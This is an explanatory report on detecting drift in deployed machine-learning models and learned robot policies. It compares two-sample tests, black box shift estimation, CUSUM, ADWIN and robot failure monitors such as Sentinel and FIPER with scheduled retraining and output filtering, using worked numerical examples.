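# Monitoring deployed AI and robots for drift: tiered warnings and failover compared with scheduled retraining and output filtering

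## How deployed models degrade, and three ways to respond

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past examples and, after its release, applies that rule to new cases. The rule stays fixed until someone retrains the model, but the cases change as customers adopt new habits, prices rise, sensors wear out, or a robot moves from the laboratory to a home kitchen. A model that did well in testing can therefore lose accuracy in use even though nobody has changed its code. Operators have three main ways to respond: they monitor the running system for signs of change and act in graded steps, retrain the model on a fixed schedule, or check each output before it takes effect.

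*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. *Drift* is distribution shift that develops over time after release. It can affect, for example, a lender's model that uses an applicant's income, debts, credit score and other details to estimate the probability of default. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) studies such a model on 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. The model is trained on loans issued before 2010 and then applied to loans from the next nine years.

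### Kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the lender starts advertising to students, so younger people apply, but an applicant with given finances is as likely to default as before. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when more borrowers default this year but their applications resemble those of last year's defaulters. In *concept drift*, P(Y | X) changes, as when interest rates rise and the income and debts that used to indicate a safe borrower now indicate a risky one. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives a delivery-drone example of each. The drone may fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime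 images, its pedestrian detector may be used in a country with more pedestrians, or its worn actuators may stop responding to commands as they once did.

These categories overlap. Suppose the share of defaulters rises from 20% to a third and defaulters still look the same. The odds of default then double for every applicant, so someone the model rates at 10% now has a risk of about 18%, and P(Y | X) has changed too. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that the forms rarely occur alone in practice.

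The distinction still matters because an operator can see a change in the inputs directly, without waiting for outcomes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change in how outcomes depend on inputs typically shows up only in *labels*, the correct answers that arrive later. Not every visible change is harmful. The students, for example, may fall well within the range that the lender's model handles. A *harmful shift* worsens the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance.

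Sometimes the fault lies in the data pipeline and the borrowers have not changed. If a broken link to a credit bureau fills missing scores with zeros, applicants look less creditworthy than they are. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, stress that a real change in the population and a pipeline fault can produce the same shift in the recorded data, but the first requires retraining or recalibration and the second requires repairing the pipeline. For credit models, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a process of elimination. When a model gets worse at separating defaulters from repayers, an analyst checks whether a changed mix of borrowers explains the loss, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes any remaining loss to deterioration of the model itself, consistent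 with concept drift.

### Time patterns

Drift also varies in pace. *Abrupt* drift replaces the old distribution at once, as when a new law bans a type of loan overnight. In *gradual* drift, the old and new distributions coexist while the new one takes a growing share, as when online applicants slowly replace those who visit a branch. Some researchers distinguish *incremental* drift, which passes through intermediate stages with no clear boundary between old and new. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of payment fraudsters who move step by step from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. In *recurring* drift, an old pattern returns, as when holiday borrowers come back every December. An operator then has reason to keep last winter's model, which may fit again.

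Cerqueira and colleagues found that most of the 14 detectors they compared did better on abrupt drifts than on gradual ones. When data changes slowly, each new batch differs little from the last.

### How often models degrade

The best-known figure comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), who reported in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that 91% of 128 pairs of model and dataset degraded. They paired four standard methods (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each time training a model on one year of data ending at a random date and testing it on data from a later date. They then divided the mean squared error at the later date by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 means no loss.

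The models degraded in different ways. Some lost accuracy slowly, while others performed well for a long period and then failed quickly. In others, the typical error stayed moderate but the spread between good and bad cases widened, which an average would hide. On one weather dataset, the neural network began to degrade after a year, whereas ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. In some hospital and airport models, errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, although the raw data had no visible seasons.

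The 91% figure is weak evidence about deployed systems in general. Nobody had deployed these models, and nobody retrained them during the simulated period, though many operators would have. All of them predict a number, so the figure does not cover classifiers, language models or robots. Of the 32 datasets, 15 come from American airports and 11 from large American companies' shares, so the datasets are far from independent. Vela and colleagues also excluded datasets with abrupt changes, which may have lowered the figure. Above all, they do not state how much the error had to grow before a pair counted as degraded.

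Their explanation also deserves some caution. They conclude that data drift alone cannot explain the failures, since models failed on data that looked stable. But a fixed model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. The experiment supports the narrower but still useful claim that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another unaffected, and that a plot of the data may not show which model will fail.

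Later work on other kinds of model found a similar pattern. Holzinger and Colletti trained image and text models on data up to a given date and tested them on later periods, using school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The models that were most accurate on data from their training period tended to lose accuracy fastest. Pretrained models with frozen internal parameters started with lower accuracy and declined more steadily.

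Records from live systems are scarcer. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined two models in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One, which predicts readmission to hospital, largely maintained its performance from January 2018 to March 2022. The other flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. That number jumped to 136 in February 2021, after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, but stayed near 22 among the original group. Two models at one hospital are too few to estimate how often models degrade, but they show that a model can remain stable and that an operator's own decision can cause a shift. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology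 AI*, treat degradation as a risk rather than a certainty, and warn against reading the 91% as a forecast for tools in their field.

### Two timescales

The drift described so far occurs across a population of cases, such as a month's loan applications, over days, months or years. A robot can also go wrong within a single run. A drone that fails to detect a tree may have only seconds to avoid it, and knowing whether the city's trees have changed since last year won't help. A software agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, can likewise delete the wrong files within minutes of starting.

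Sinha and colleagues distinguish three timescales, which are split-second decisions, whole episodes such as one delivery, and the long cycle in which engineers collect data and retrain. This section groups decisions and episodes together as the short timescale. The statistics differ between the short and long timescales. Most drift tests assume that cases are independent, but a self-driving car usually meets one kind of weather on a given trip, so its inputs differ from the varied training data even when nothing is wrong. A run of missed detections can also cause a collision, even if a single one may be harmless.

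"Earlier" therefore has two meanings. An early alarm gives the lender weeks before losses exceed the tolerance and gives the drone enough room to brake, so a method that is early enough for one can be useless for the other.

### Delays and false alarms

*Label delay* is the wait between a prediction and learning whether it was right. Leest and colleagues list typical cases: a bank may confirm fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, and a loan default becomes known only months after the decision to lend. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between a change and the alarm. *Lead time* runs from the alarm to the failure it warns of, so

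lead time = time from change to failure − detection delay

If detection takes longer than the failure does, the lead time is negative and the alarm comes after the damage. A positive lead time is little more useful if it is shorter than the time needed to respond.

The *false-alarm rate* measures how often a monitor signals when nothing harmful has changed. Statisticians usually count only alarms raised when nothing has changed at all, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the rate as the reciprocal of the average time to such an alarm. The difference matters because an analyst can waste an afternoon investigating a real but harmless change in the applicants.

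Detection delay and the time between false alarms both depend on how fast the data arrive. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes a procedure that needs 60 samples to detect a change, which takes two months at one sample a day and one second at 60 samples a second. If a monitor raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, a lender who checks daily will get one about every 27 years, while a robot that checks ten times a second will stop unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

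Reducing false alarms tends to delay the detection of real shifts. Suppose the lender's model misjudges 20% of loans in normal times and 25% after a harmful shift, and the lender computes the error rate each month from 400 loans. In normal times, the monthly rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points from chance alone (√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400)). An alarm set at 24% goes off falsely in about one normal month in 44 and takes an average of 1.5 months to detect the shift. Raising the threshold to 26% cuts false alarms to about one normal month in 740 but doubles the average wait to 3.1 months. The lender could instead pool four months of data into a batch of 1,600 loans and set the alarm at 23%. False alarms would stay rare, and the first full batch after the shift would trigger the alarm 97% of the time, but that batch would take four months to fill. The label delay adds to all of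 these waits.

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes change detection as a balance between the losses from late detection and those from false alarms. When Cerqueira and colleagues score a detector, they count an alarm as false and the change as missed if the alarm comes too long after the change is complete. How long is too long depends on the application.

### Three ways to respond

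Monitoring relies on two kinds of detector. A *drift detector* is a statistical procedure that detects changes in the distribution of a stream of inputs, outputs or errors. A *failure detector* checks whether a single robot run or agent task is going wrong while it is in progress. Operators can attach several *warning tiers* to either, each with its own threshold and prescribed response. The strongest response is usually *failover*, which means switching to a simpler model or controller, an earlier version, a person or a safe stop.

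*Periodic retraining* refits the model at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone has seen drift. *Drift-triggered retraining* starts only when a monitor signals drift, so this report groups it with monitoring. An *output filter* checks a single output and can block, change or escalate it before it takes effect. An *action filter* does the same for a robot's command or an agent's tool call.

| Approach | What it observes | Needs labels? | When it acts | What it can repair |
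|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring with graded responses | Streams of inputs, outputs or errors; the course of a single run | Only to track errors, which most concept drift requires | After an alarm | Nothing by itself; it prompts failover, pipeline repair or retraining |
| Periodic retraining | Data collected since the last refit | Yes, for ordinary predictive models | At fixed intervals | A model that has fallen behind its population |
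| Output or action filtering | One output or action at a time | Not at the moment of use, though its builders may need them | Before the output takes effect | That one output; the model stays as it was |

An operator can combine all three responses, which fail under different conditions. Suppose interest rates jump in March and previously safe borrowers begin to struggle. The applications look the same as before, so a detector that monitors only inputs raises no warning, and one that monitors errors can't raise one until the first defaults. Retraining in June has the same problem. Few loans made after March have had time to default, so the model relearns the old relationship between applications and defaults. An output filter that refuses any loan whose repayments at the new rate exceed a set share of income works from the first day, but only if someone has already written that rule.

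Input monitoring handles a broken credit-bureau link better than scheduled retraining does. A monitor can detect the surge of zeros within a day, while a scheduled refit may train the next model on the faulty data. Yousef and colleagues advise laboratories to find the cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain.

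## The case for monitoring: how drift detectors work

A data link can break or a law can change at any time, so a hospital that reviews its model every January may use a faulty one for eleven months, or spend January repairing one that works. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) include this in their case for monitoring in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*. They write that hospitals have by default relied on user complaints to find failing models, and by then clinicians may have stopped trusting the tool. Automated monitoring can run in the background and prompt an update when a model needs one, so data scientists can concentrate on the models in most trouble.

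Label delay strengthens the case for monitoring, because a lender has a borrower's income and debts on the day of the application but learns only later whether the borrower repays. Some detectors use only the early information and compare recent inputs or outputs with older ones. Others wait for labels and track the model's errors. Supporters of monitoring usually want both kinds of detector, because a change in the inputs is only indirect evidence of failure.

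### Comparing inputs with two-sample tests

The lender can keep a reference sample of applications from the training period and compare it with last week's applications. A *two-sample test* calculates the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. The monitor signals when the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 5%.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature, such as income. For every income z, it takes the share of applicants who earn z or less in each sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

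Z = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_new(z)|

If 40% of the reference applicants and 52% of last week's applicants earn $40,000 or less, the gap at $40,000 is 0.12. With 500 applicants in each sample, any gap above about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level, so the monitor signals drift. The test needs no labels and no assumptions about the shape of the income distribution.

But testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. Incomes and debts might each keep their old distribution while the largest debts move from high earners to low earners. Every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would pass, although the new applicants are much riskier. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares all the features together. It uses a kernel k, which is a similarity score close to 1 for two nearly identical applicants and close to 0 for two very different ones:

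MMD² = average k within the reference sample + average k within the new sample − 2 × average k between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, two applicants from different samples are on average as alike as two from the same sample, so the terms roughly cancel. To get a p-value, an analyst pools the applicants, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split gives a larger value than the real one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the test requires a lot of computation on large samples.

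In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared such tests on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise to the images, rotated them, or removed some of one class, and recorded how often each test detected the change. To their surprise, running many one-dimensional tests worked about as well as maximum mean discrepancy. The best results overall came from Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the probabilities a classifier assigned to each class. These tests detected the change in 47% of trials with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000.

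That best method needed only 20 images to detect large changes in more than half of trials, but 10,000 to detect small ones as often. Changes that affected only a tenth of the images were also harder to detect. The changes were mostly artificial, so the percentages don't transfer directly to loans or X-rays, but the results suggest that monitoring a system with little traffic will miss subtle shifts.

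Neither test can detect the earlier example of concept drift, in which interest rates rise but the applications stay the same.

### Testing the model's outputs

A monitor can test a classifier's few output probabilities instead of its hundreds of input features. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a clinic whose X-ray model normally predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of patients, but one January predicts it in 5%. The model hasn't changed, so the X-rays must have, but the 5% is not a reliable estimate of how many patients are ill. The paper's method, *black box shift estimation*, corrects the estimate using the model's known pattern of errors.

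The lender could apply the method as follows. On held-out loans with known outcomes, its model flags 60% of eventual defaulters and, wrongly, 10% of those who repay. With a 20% default rate, it flags 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% of applicants. This quarter it flags 25%. If q is the new default rate, then

0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.25

and q = 30%. The lender has an estimate of the rise months before the defaults occur, and the rise is twice as large as the change in flags suggests. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, C w = μ. Here C is the confusion matrix, which records how often each predicted class occurs together with each true class in the held-out data, μ holds the new frequencies of the predicted classes, and w gives the factor by which each true class has grown or shrunk.

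The estimate depends on three assumptions. The change must be a label shift, so that this year's defaulters look like last year's. Every class in the new data must have occurred in the training data. The confusion matrix must be invertible, which it isn't if the model flags defaulters and repayers at the same rate. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated, although a better model gives a more precise estimate.

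Under these conditions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the true class shares change. A monitor can then test one column of predictions instead of the features. On handwritten digits, this test was more sensitive than kernel tests on the raw images and nearly matched an idealised test that used the true labels.

The estimate depends on the label-shift assumption more than the alarm does. If the lender starts advertising to students and its model flags more of them, the monitor correctly signals a change, but the estimated 30% default rate may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on outputs detected many changes that were not label shifts. Output tests can still miss changes that don't affect the model's predictions, including any concept drift that leaves the applications unchanged.

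### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

Once labels arrive, the lender can record each prediction as right or wrong and measure the error rate directly. The simplest procedure, called a Shewhart chart, compares each new batch with a threshold, as in the earlier example of monthly error rates. It ignores earlier batches, so three mildly bad months in a row count for no more than one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* calls this "information loss" and presents the cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM) as the remedy.

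CUSUM needs two distributions, f₀ for normal operation and f₁ for the change the operator wants to detect. It keeps a running score W, which starts at zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ)])

Here Xₙ is the newest observation. The logarithm is positive if that observation is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if it is less likely. The procedure signals when W reaches a threshold b.

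Suppose a model normally errs on 5% of cases and its operator wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each error adds log(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.69 to the score, and each correct prediction subtracts about 0.054, so about 13 correct predictions cancel one error. At a 5% error rate, the score falls by an average of 0.017 per case until it reaches the floor at zero. At 10%, it rises by an average of 0.021 per case until it reaches the threshold. Without the floor, a long period of low error would push the score far below zero and delay the alarm when the error rate rose.

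A CUSUM can detect drift sooner than monthly checks. In the earlier example, the stricter monthly threshold took an average of 3.1 months to detect the rise in the lender's error rate. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would take about 2.2 months, or 900 loans.

The operator has to choose f₁ in advance, and this choice affects which increases in error the detector catches quickly. If a CUSUM is designed for a rise from 5% to 10%, its score rises on average only when the true error rate exceeds about 7.2%. If the error rate settles at 7%, the score keeps returning to zero and may take a very long time to reach the threshold. That is useful if the operator can tolerate a 7% error rate, but it's a serious flaw if that rate already does harm.

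### The limit on detection delay

How quickly could any detector respond? According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the statistician Gary Lorden developed the first minimax theory of change detection in 1971. It judges a procedure by its average delay in the worst case, among procedures with at least a given mean time between false alarms. The central quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions:

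D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) log[f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

This is the average amount by which one observation raises the unfloored CUSUM score after the change. A larger divergence means that each case carries more evidence. For rare false alarms, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ log(mean number of cases between false alarms) / D(f₁‖f₀)

Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 predictions. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21. For a rise in errors from 5% to 10%, the divergence is 0.0207, and the formula gives a delay of about 446 labelled cases. For a rise to 20%, the divergence is 0.140 and the delay is about 66 cases. Halving the false-alarm rate adds only about 34 cases to the first delay and 5 to the second, because the delay grows with the logarithm.

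The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, and at one in 10,000 cases it overstates the delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives bounds that hold for any threshold. A CUSUM with threshold b averages at least eᵇ cases between false alarms, so b = 9.21 keeps them to about one in 10,000 cases or fewer. The average delay is then at most about 559 cases for the smaller rise and 86 for the larger. But with these error rates, that threshold produces fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 cases. If the operator lowers it until false alarms occur once in 10,000, the delay falls to roughly 200 cases for the smaller rise and 40 for the larger. *Quickest Change Detection* recounts later proofs that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any procedure with the same false-alarm rate, provided that the cases are independent and f₀ and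 f₁ are correct. The lower figures are therefore close to the shortest delays that any procedure can achieve at that rate.

All of these delays count labelled cases. If each label arrives 30 days after its prediction, the first evidence of a change also arrives 30 days late. With the formula's figures of 446 and 66 cases, the total wait in days is:

| Predictions per day | Errors rise from 5% to 10% | Errors rise from 5% to 20% |
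|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 37 |
| 100 | 34 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 |

In the first case, a model making 100 predictions a day makes about 170 extra errors before the alarm. A better detector would save at most a few days, because nearly all of the delay is spent waiting for labels. A busy operator gains more by finding a faster substitute for the label. For instance, a radiology department can compare a model's finding with the radiologist's report on the same scan, although the report may be wrong.

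Real detectors can also fall far short of the theoretical limit when f₀ and f₁ are unknown. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the theory to language models that begin to make unsupported statements partway through an answer. Allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), he estimated a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. His best detectors, neural networks trained to accumulate evidence as CUSUM does, took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught. They missed more than two-thirds of cases, and counting the misses raised the delay to 56–66 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed bell-shaped distributions took 41 tokens.

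Itkin attributes most of the gap to the trained score, which captured less than a quarter of the divergence he estimated. That estimate is uncertain because it uses the same bell-shaped approximation that he rejects as a description of the data. The misses are stronger evidence of the difficulty because they don't depend on the calculated minimum.

### ADWIN's adaptive window

Operators often don't know the normal error rate or how large the next change will be. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published ADWIN (*adaptive windowing*) in 2007 for this situation. It keeps a window of recent results, typically 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and adjusts the window's length as new results arrive.

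When a new result arrives, ADWIN adds it to the window, splits the window into an older and a newer part at different points, and compares the error rates of the two parts for each split. If the rates differ by more than a threshold ε, it signals a change, drops the oldest results and checks again. While the error rate stays stable, the window grows and the estimate of that rate becomes more precise. After a change, the window shrinks to the recent results, which an operator can also use to decide which data to retrain on.

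In its basic form, the threshold is

ε = √( log(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ results, n is their total, and δ limits the probability of a false cut at each step. When the newer part is short, m is small and the threshold is high, so a few unlucky errors won't trigger an alarm. ADWIN divides δ by n to compensate for the many places where it could cut. To save memory, it keeps summaries in buckets of increasing size instead of storing every result, so its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

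This flexibility comes with a longer delay. Suppose the window holds 10,000 results with a 5% error rate, and δ is 0.002. Under the basic formula, the difference exceeds the threshold after about 5,300 new cases if the error rate rises to 10%, and after about 390 if it rises to 20%. A tighter version that uses the observed variance reduces these numbers to about 1,200 and 190, still well above the 446 and 66 from the delay formula. The comparison is rough because δ is not the same as a mean time between false alarms.

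ADWIN needs labels to track errors, so any delay in getting labels adds to the time it takes to detect drift. The same is true of the Drift Detection Method, an older procedure that adds a warning level below its alarm. Without labels, an operator can use ADWIN to track a bounded quantity such as the model's confidence, but it then detects changes in confidence, and an overconfident model's average confidence may stay the same while its errors increase. An average can also hide a problem in a subgroup. If errors double for the tenth of applicants who are self-employed, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%, and ADWIN may need hundreds of thousands of cases to detect the change. A separate window for the self-employed would detect it sooner, but would add another detector that can raise false alarms.

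### Alarms about trivial changes

Testing more features produces more false alarms. If the lender tests 200 features every week at the 5% level, it should expect ten false alarms a week even when nothing has changed. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week at or below 5%, however the features are related.

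The stricter level makes real changes harder to detect. With 500 applicants in each sample, the gap needed for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarm rises from 0.086 to 0.134, so the income gap of 0.12 in the earlier example would no longer trigger one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it allows an occasional false alarm and limits only the expected share of alarms that are false. Its usual guarantee requires assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. Rabanser and colleagues chose Bonferroni because they couldn't make strong assumptions about that dependence.

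Even after correcting for the number of features, the lender can expect two or three false alarms a year if it tests at the 5% level every week. To reduce them, it can use a stricter weekly level or a procedure such as CUSUM, whose threshold is set in terms of the time between false alarms.

Very large samples cause another problem, which these corrections cannot solve. The gap needed for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarm shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 150,000 applicants in each sample, a gap of half a percentage point is enough to trigger an alarm at the 5% level. Such a gap may be real but have no effect on the model.

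Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers had long treated as randomly divided. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the team judged the shift harmless to the classifier. A stricter correction for multiple testing would be the wrong remedy, because the alarm was statistically correct.

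An operator can instead require both a small p-value and a minimum effect, such as by ignoring any income gap below five percentage points. Choosing that minimum takes some knowledge of how the model uses income. Other methods try to signal only harmful shifts. Even a monitor that tracks errors directly needs a tolerance. Davis and colleagues (2024) write that one limitation of data-driven monitoring is that a statistically significant change in performance may trigger an update with no clinical value.

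### Who asks for monitoring

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand jointly recommend that hospitals re-evaluate every AI model at least once a year, and more often if a failure would put patients at greater risk (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*). They also recommend tracking changes in equipment, scanning protocols and patient demographics, any of which could prompt an earlier review.

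The societies see "significant advantages" in continuous monitoring where it is feasible. In their hypothetical example, a hospital's model for detecting brain bleeds becomes less accurate. With continuous records, staff might trace the loss to a single scanner and see that it began after a software upgrade. A yearly review could find the same fault, but perhaps many months later. For AI that works without a radiologist's supervision, Brady and colleagues consider robust continuous monitoring necessary before deployment.

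They acknowledge that building such a system in-house would probably cost too much for most institutions, and that many models lack an outcome that anyone can check in real time. They also cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess the accuracy of their AI tools. Their statement is good evidence of what specialists want, but much weaker evidence that continuous monitoring improves outcomes, because they did not test this.

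Government bodies also call for monitoring, with different degrees of legal force. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. As of October 2026, the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends monitoring AI systems in production in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023.

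The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device. In December 2024 it finalised guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, which let a manufacturer update a model within limits the agency has approved in advance. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of AI-enabled devices, including plans to monitor their performance after release. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers as a regulation does. Article 72 and the radiology statement leave the choice of test, threshold and false-alarm rate to whoever runs the monitoring.

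## Monitoring robots while they act

A drift detector usually needs dozens or hundreds of cases to detect a change. But a robot about to knock over a box may need help within seconds, and its failure detector has data from only one unfinished run.

The robots discussed here follow a *policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Engineers usually train it by *imitation learning*, teaching it to reproduce human demonstrations. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), such policies face open-ended variation, distribution shift and compounding errors. Errors compound because each movement changes what the robot sees next. If a robot pushes a chair slightly off-centre, the chair turns to an angle the demonstrations never showed, and the next push turns it further.

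A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the scene looks unfamiliar, but this signal is unreliable alone. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tested it on two simulated robots that close a box with three lids. When the researchers changed the box's size beyond anything in the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that measured only how unfamiliar the scene looked raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs. The signal still has some value, because unfamiliar scenes tended to accompany failure on another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place.

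Unusual actions are no better evidence, because several different actions may be correct. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the average of those two paths may even be wrong, since it leads into the obstacle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a robot may stack three blocks in any of six arrangements. A *generative policy* learns from demonstrations of all the options and samples one, so two good runs can look quite different.

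### Sentinel: consistent plans and visible progress

Generative policies often plan in *action chunks*. In the box task, the policy plans 16 movements, the robot carries out the first four, and the policy plans again. The last 12 movements of the old plan therefore cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one. Sentinel, Agia and colleagues' monitor, checks whether the two plans agree over those moments.

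Two single plans could differ by chance, so Sentinel samples 32 or 256 plans each time, depending on the task, and measures the distance D between the old set and the new one. One of its distance measures is maximum mean discrepancy, the two-sample statistic described earlier. If both sets contain a similar mix of left and right turns, D is small. If the plans swing from one side to the other at each step, D is large. Sentinel adds up the distances and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold γ:

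D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ > γ

A policy can also fail consistently, for example by steadily placing an object in the wrong spot. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model receives a video of the run, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is still on course to complete the task. An alarm from either part stops the run.

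In the box task, Sentinel detected every failure and raised a false alarm in 13% of successful runs. In a separate test, the changes mostly caused steady failures. The consistency check detected only 44% of these. Adding the vision-language model raised the figure to 93% but increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. On a real mobile robot that pushes a chair under a table, Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. Ten failures is a small sample, though, and a monitor that detects only 75% of failures would catch all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

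Sentinel's running total can only grow, because every distance D is positive, whereas a CUSUM score tends to fall during normal operation. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Römer and colleagues conclude from their own comparison that a running total detects failures mainly by their length, which makes the alarm late.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

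Engineers often have no recorded failures to learn from, since producing them could damage the robot. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from successful runs alone. An engineer records M successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th score in the list, where

k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

and δ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate per successful run. With 50 runs and a δ of 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

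If a new successful run resembles the 50 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. Because this calculation uses only ranks, it requires no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. The 3.9% applies to the whole run, however often the monitor checks it, because the method uses the run's highest score.

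The guarantee is weak when there are few runs. With 10 runs, even setting the threshold at the highest recorded score guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1/11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% takes at least 19 runs. Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues each calibrated their real-robot monitors on only 10 runs.

The larger problem is that the method assumes new successful runs resemble the old ones. Operators want a monitor because conditions may change, and a robot that succeeds in a new kitchen may produce higher scores than it did in the laboratory. The method also doesn't limit the share of failures that the monitor misses. An engineer would need recorded failures as well to do that.

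### FIPER: unfamiliar scenes and scattered plans

Römer and colleagues built FIPER on the idea that an unfamiliar scene is dangerous mainly when the policy's plans also become uncertain. FIPER calculates one score for how unfamiliar the scene is and another for how uncertain the plans are.

The scene score comes from two small networks. The first has random, fixed parameters, and engineers train the second to reproduce its output on scenes from successful runs. Their outputs match on familiar scenes but tend to differ on new ones, so the size of the difference measures how new a scene is. Both networks receive the policy's internal summary of the image instead of the raw pixels, and this summary leaves out some details that don't matter for the task.

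For the plan score, FIPER samples many plans, sorts the planned positions into bins, and computes the entropy

E = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of plans in each bin. If half the plans go left and half go right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two paths are. If the plans spread evenly over eight bins, it is 3 bits. Variance would be misleading here, because two tight clusters that lie far apart have a high variance even though each is a good plan. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps, which avoids the problem of the ever-growing total.

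FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues compared this AND rule with an OR rule under three kinds of threshold. A constant threshold stays the same throughout the run. A band follows the average score over time, with a margin wide enough for the whole run. A stepwise threshold uses a separate cutoff for each moment, so the score has many chances to exceed one, and the conformal limit on false alarms does not apply to this threshold.

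| Rule | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average alarm time (% of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| AND | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| AND | Stepwise | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| OR | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| OR | Band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| OR | Stepwise | 100% | 95% | 2% |

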